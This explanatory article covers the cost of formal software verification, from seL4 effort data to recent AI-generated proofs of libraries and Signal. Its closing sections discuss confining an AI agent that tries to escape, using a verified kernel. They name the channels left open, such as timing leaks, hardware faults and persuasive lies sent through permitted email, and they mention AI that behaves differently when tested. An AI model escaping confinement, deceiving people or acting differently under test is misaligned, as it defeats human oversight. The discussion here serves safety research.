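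No formula could work for every program. Matichuk points out that a tiny program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and verifying that it never finds any means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Conversely, a program with 100,000 lines of intricate code is trivial to verify if its main function returns immediately without running them. He expects few such cases in practice, because most of the work in verifying ordinary software is going through the whole program for each property, not solving hard mathematical problems.

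Klein and colleagues listed further obstacles to prediction. They measured finished specifications, but in a real project the specification keeps changing while people work on the proof. They suggested starting with a model from an earlier project and refining it as the new one progresses. The studies also covered only the first development of a proof, not its maintenance, and there was little evidence from outside seL4 for anything except the quadratic pattern.

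*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) describes a way to plan and estimate proofs without data from similar projects, and reports a trial of it on a small kernel that was still being verified.

### What splitting a system would save

Heiser uses the quadratic relationship to consider how modularity, dividing a system into largely independent parts, would affect verification effort. If verifying a specification of size S takes S² units of effort, and the system is split into k independent parts of equal size, then each part takes (S/k)² units and all of them together take k × (S/k)² = S²/k.

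seL4 can serve as an example, with a specification of about 4,900 lines and 11 person-years for the two refinements. A system with a specification ten times as long would cost a hundred times as much, or 1,100 person-years. If it consisted of ten independent parts, each the size of seL4, the total would be only 110 person-years.

Heiser calls this calculation "vastly over-simplified". Real parts differ in size, their specifications add up to more than the specification of the whole, and someone has to prove that the parts work together as intended. If describing the interfaces made each part's specification 20% longer, each part would take 44% more effort and the total would rise to about 158 person-years, not counting the proof that the parts work together. That is still about a seventh of the effort needed without splitting.

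Heiser doesn't think anyone could have verified seL4 itself more cheaply this way, because its designers had already moved everything separable out of the kernel. He says every supposedly similar but simpler or more modular system he has seen gave up generality, performance or both.

Four of the six projects in the 2015 study were about seL4, so the quadratic relationship between specification size and proof size may not extend to all other systems. Matichuk speculates that it will hold most consistently for invariants of code that is not modular. In systems with better separation between their parts, proof size may grow more slowly.

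### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often compare verification projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless, partly because the amount of proof depends on what the specification requires. Proving only that a sorting function's output is in order takes less work than proving its full specification, even though the code is the same.

His other objection is that a ratio is a fair basis for comparison only if the two quantities grow in proportion. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, a larger system will have a worse ratio even when the people verifying it are just as efficient. The table below gives his figures for six systems, in thousands of lines. The last column, added here, divides the proof size by the square of the specification size.

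| System | Main method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed, larger | automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
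| Unnamed, smaller | automatic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

By the usual ratio, seL4 needed three times as much proof as SeKVM, but after allowing for the size of the specification, it needed slightly less. The automatic systems, in which solvers did most of the proof search, still do well by this second measure, except for the smallest. Heiser suspects that fixed overhead dominates in such a small system.

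The correction is uncertain because it applies a pattern found among the lemmas of single projects to lines of specification in different projects, written in different languages. Heiser, who has a stake in how seL4 compares, warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few systems. But his sorting example doesn't depend on the quadratic relationship, and it still shows that the ratio of proof to code cannot measure efficiency on its own.

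The same caution applies to costs per line of code, such as those in Heiser's earlier comparison of the BilbyFS file system with seL4. If cost grows faster than size, a small piece of code will cost less per line to verify than a large one, whatever language it is written in. Some of the saving credited to Cogent may therefore reflect how little code the team verified.

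## What the figures imply for large and AI-based systems

The seL4 project had proved functional correctness for about 10,000 lines of C, but in 2010 Klein concluded from its figures that such proofs cost too much for everyday software. For systems with millions of lines, even well-structured ones, they seemed infeasible "at this stage". But he didn't regard 10,000 lines as the limit, because the parts of a microkernel depend on one another unusually heavily. He expected application programs, and operating system services outside the kernel, to be much better targets.

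The limit also depended on the property being verified. Klein noted that automated tools were making progress on fairly simple properties of very large programs. Complex safety and security properties, and any that relied on part of such a program being functionally correct, were still out of reach.

For these he proposed the approach of the secure access controller, which leaves everything except a small trusted part unverified.

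### The helicopter test and generated proofs

A DARPA programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tried this on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer ran seL4, which separated critical software, such as flight planning, from Linux virtual machines containing proprietary code. The programme's red team, which attacked the vehicles to test them, was given full control of a Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. In 2017 Klein and colleagues reported that the team could not break out of it or harm the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked the baseline versions of the programme's test vehicles.

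Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a failed attack doesn't prove security. But it does test whether the assumptions about hardware and configuration are realistic, which the proof cannot do.

The group's other approach to larger systems was to generate code and proof together, as the Cogent compiler does. Klein and colleagues thought the main benefit was that people could prove further properties about the simpler Cogent program and use the generated proof to carry them over to the C code. The seL4 team had saved effort in the same way by proving security properties on the abstract specification.

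Both routes reduce how much proof people have to write. In 2017, Klein and colleagues still considered automated methods too weak to find large, deep proofs on their own, so the cost studies measured human labour. Other people later did most of the work on what AI would change.

### AI on existing seL4 theorems

Some of the first tests used theorems that the seL4 team had already proved. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. The model, AutoReal-Prover, writes a complete proof in one go, which Isabelle then checks. It proved 341 of the theorems (51.67%).

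He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, proved up to 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems by searching for each proof step by step. Their language model proposes a next step and Isabelle runs it. Other tools discard any intermediate claim for which they find a counterexample. If the search fails, an automatic prover searches the library for lemmas that might complete the proof.

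In both tests, people had already done much of the work. Every theorem came with a precise statement that was known to be true and useful. AutoReal-Prover also received the relevant definitions and supporting lemmas. He and colleagues describe verification as two tasks, writing specifications and proving them, and their system automates only the proving.

The original verifiers had to discover many of those statements, including the invariants, so a success rate of 77.6% doesn't mean that AI would have saved 77.6% of the original labour. He and colleagues also reported a closer measure of the labour saved, finding that experts' proof-writing effort fell by 79.8% on average when they worked with the system.

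These two systems use small models, and general-purpose AI has since become much better at this work. He and colleagues found that two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, could not prove a seL4 theorem whose human proof has three steps. In the summer of 2026, Traytel gave Claude a recent paper in financial mathematics and asked it to prove the main result in Isabelle (*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, 2026). Traytel knew little about the subject and mostly encouraged Claude to keep going. Claude finished after three weeks, with a proof of more than 100,000 lines, about as many as in the proof of seL4's first refinement.

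The paper supplied the overall argument, but Claude had to find the intermediate lemmas itself. Someone verifying new software usually has no such paper to follow.

### Compiled libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form, so the proofs don't depend on a compiler.

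The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes input to a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The proofs cover only these entry points and assume that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux is accurate.

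According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to write a separate one for each library. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, another proof assistant, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, which is roughly the size of all the seL4 proofs together in 2017. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

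The property is valuable because memory errors cause 70% of all vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. But it is much weaker than functional correctness. A sorting function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because the function never crashes. Klein already expected proofs of such simple properties to scale, although the number of libraries is well beyond what he could have expected in 2010.

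OpenNET reports that in the same project Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. This result is stronger and closer to what the seL4 team proved, and the requirements, in this case the standard, again existed before the project began.

### The Signal protocol

Google DeepMind's project on the Signal messenger dealt with more demanding properties, including authentication and forward secrecy. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (November 2026) used teams of AI agents to verify machine code containing libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol.

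The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", perhaps because it counts only part of the work. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security properties and define what each processor instruction does. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own.

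EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. It also lists several limits:

- The researchers verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal, and only for setting up conversations between two people and exchanging messages.
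- They excluded key generation, so the proofs would not reveal a flaw that made keys predictable.
- They assumed that the underlying cryptographic building blocks are secure.
- For attackers with a quantum computer, they proved only that the initial handshake stays secret, and they did so in a more idealised model of cryptography.

To check that their specifications were strict enough to catch real errors, the researchers put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. For each bug, they produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version violated a security theorem.

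### What happens to the cost estimates

At the seL4 rate of roughly 12,500 lines of proof per person-year, the Signal proofs would have taken 520 person-years and the library proofs 14,400.

| Proof | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 first refinement | 100,070 | 8 person-years |
| Theorem in financial mathematics | over 100,000 | 3 weeks, with occasional prompts |
| Move borrow checker | 39,000 | 27 working days |
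| Signal | about 6.5 million | 4 weeks |

The Move figures come from slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified a component that rejects unsafe programs in Move, a language for blockchain contracts. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas, one of which, about function calls, took two days.

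Sergey's work would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, so AI made it about four or five times faster. Even the estimate without AI implies 80,000 to 90,000 lines a year, six or seven times the seL4 rate, so lines in different projects and proof assistants clearly don't represent the same amount of work. AI may also write longer proofs than people would, so the millions of lines in the Signal project are weak evidence of how hard the theorems were.

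The quadratic relationship between the size of a statement and the length of its proof may still hold, but if it does, machines will do most of the work. Matichuk extrapolated that 100,000 lines of code would need tens of millions of lines of proof, which seemed prohibitive when people had to write them. Claude wrote several times that many for the 123 libraries, but those were separate proofs about separate programs. A single system of the same total size could be much harder to verify, because its invariants may have to hold across all of it.

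The relationship between specification size and code size matters more when AI writes the proofs, because people still have to read the specifications. A system with ten times the specification of seL4, for example, might need a hundred times as much proof, but people would have only ten times as much specification to check. Human effort might then grow roughly in line with the size of the system, while the computation needed grows faster. Nobody has tested this on systems of increasing size.

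Klein anticipated this division of labour when he discussed certification in 2010. He argued that because a machine checks the proof, an evaluator needs to scrutinise only the specification and the lowest-level model, such as the meaning of C. That model can be reused for other products. Part of the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project can also be reused, since the definitions of processor instructions don't depend on Signal. Still, 26,000 lines is three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

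### How much work specifications take

According to the seL4 accounts, writing the specifications took half a person-year of the 20.5 spent on the correctness proof. If proofs took no effort, almost all of that work would seem to disappear.

That half year doesn't include the design work on the Haskell prototype or the 18.5 person-months later spent tightening the abstract specification and repairing proofs for the confidentiality proof. AI could now do many of those repairs, but someone would still have to notice that the specification permits a leak.

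Companies that use AI for verification have reached similar conclusions. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a blog post by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that writing the trusted definitions was harder than producing the proofs. Claude could generate proofs with little supervision because Lean rejects incorrect ones, but people had to check the formal statements against the English theorems in the original paper. The work also exposed an error in that paper, which claimed a stronger form of secrecy for one protocol than the protocol provides.

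Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and the specification it is given. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in human expertise remaining valuable, but their argument follows from what a proof is.

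AI can also help people write specifications, as it did in the Signal project. Tests such as reintroducing old bugs can show whether a specification rules out particular mistakes, but not whether it rules out every mistake people would care about.

### Verifying software and confining AI

People often conflate three claims about AI and formal verification: that AI can verify ordinary software, that verified software can confine an AI system, and that people can prove an AI system's own behaviour is safe.

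The evidence that AI can verify ordinary software is now strong. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change the economics of verification, partly because a small, reliable checker rejects any invalid proof a language model invents. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, makes the broader claim that verification can scale if AI automates the proofs. The results of late 2026 support this for generic properties of many libraries and for security properties of one carefully chosen program. They don't yet include full functional correctness for a single system with millions of lines of code, which Klein called infeasible. But the main obstacle he described was the cost of human work, and that has fallen sharply.

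Confining an AI system with verified software applies the isolation approach. The seL4 theorem covers malicious programs, so it also holds for an AI agent trying to escape. Nobody needs to understand the agent or specify what it will do. If the agent has no capability for the network card, it cannot use the card directly, however intelligent it is.

The costs of seL4 apply quite directly here, because they are the costs of building such a barrier. Setting one up correctly also takes work. Klein found that the actual arrangement of kernel objects and access rights in his secure access controller was much more complicated than the simple design diagram. His group developed a formal language, capDL, to describe such arrangements, so that a program could set them up automatically and verifiers could analyse the same description.

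A barrier of this kind controls only the channels it covers, so timing leaks and hardware faults remain possible. The seL4 proofs also don't restrict what an agent does with the access people deliberately give it. For example, an agent allowed to send email can send a persuasive lie without violating any property proved about the kernel.

### Proving an AI system's behaviour safe

The most ambitious of the three ideas is to prove that the AI system itself acts safely. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm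 instead of an absolute guarantee.

Supporters of this approach argue that testing can't cover every situation a powerful AI system will meet, and that a system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof would cover every situation in the formal model. People could also accept proofs written by an AI they don't trust, since a simple checker would catch any error in the proof. The Signal and library results make this last argument much stronger than it was in 2024.

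In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about a model, not the world. He argues that nobody has models or measurements good enough to support a strong guarantee against the most serious dangers. In the helicopter example, proving that the Linux virtual machine cannot change the flight planner's memory requires a model of the computer, and engineers can describe the relevant parts precisely. But proving that the helicopter will never injure anyone would require a model of the weather, mechanical wear and the people on the ground.

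The history of seL4 gives this objection some support, because the defects found after the 2009 proof were in the unverified code and the assumptions. For an AI system acting in the world, the assumptions would be far more extensive and much harder to check.

Klein's figures can't settle this dispute, because they come from systems whose correct behaviour people knew how to specify. Cheaper proofs help with the verifier, but they don't by themselves provide an accurate world model or an agreed definition of harm.

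Narrower guarantees avoid part of this problem. If an AI system controls a drug pump, a small verified program between the two could block any command that would exceed a fixed dose per hour. The program's specification would fit on a page, and the AI could remain unverified. The proof would not show that a dose below the limit is right for a particular patient.
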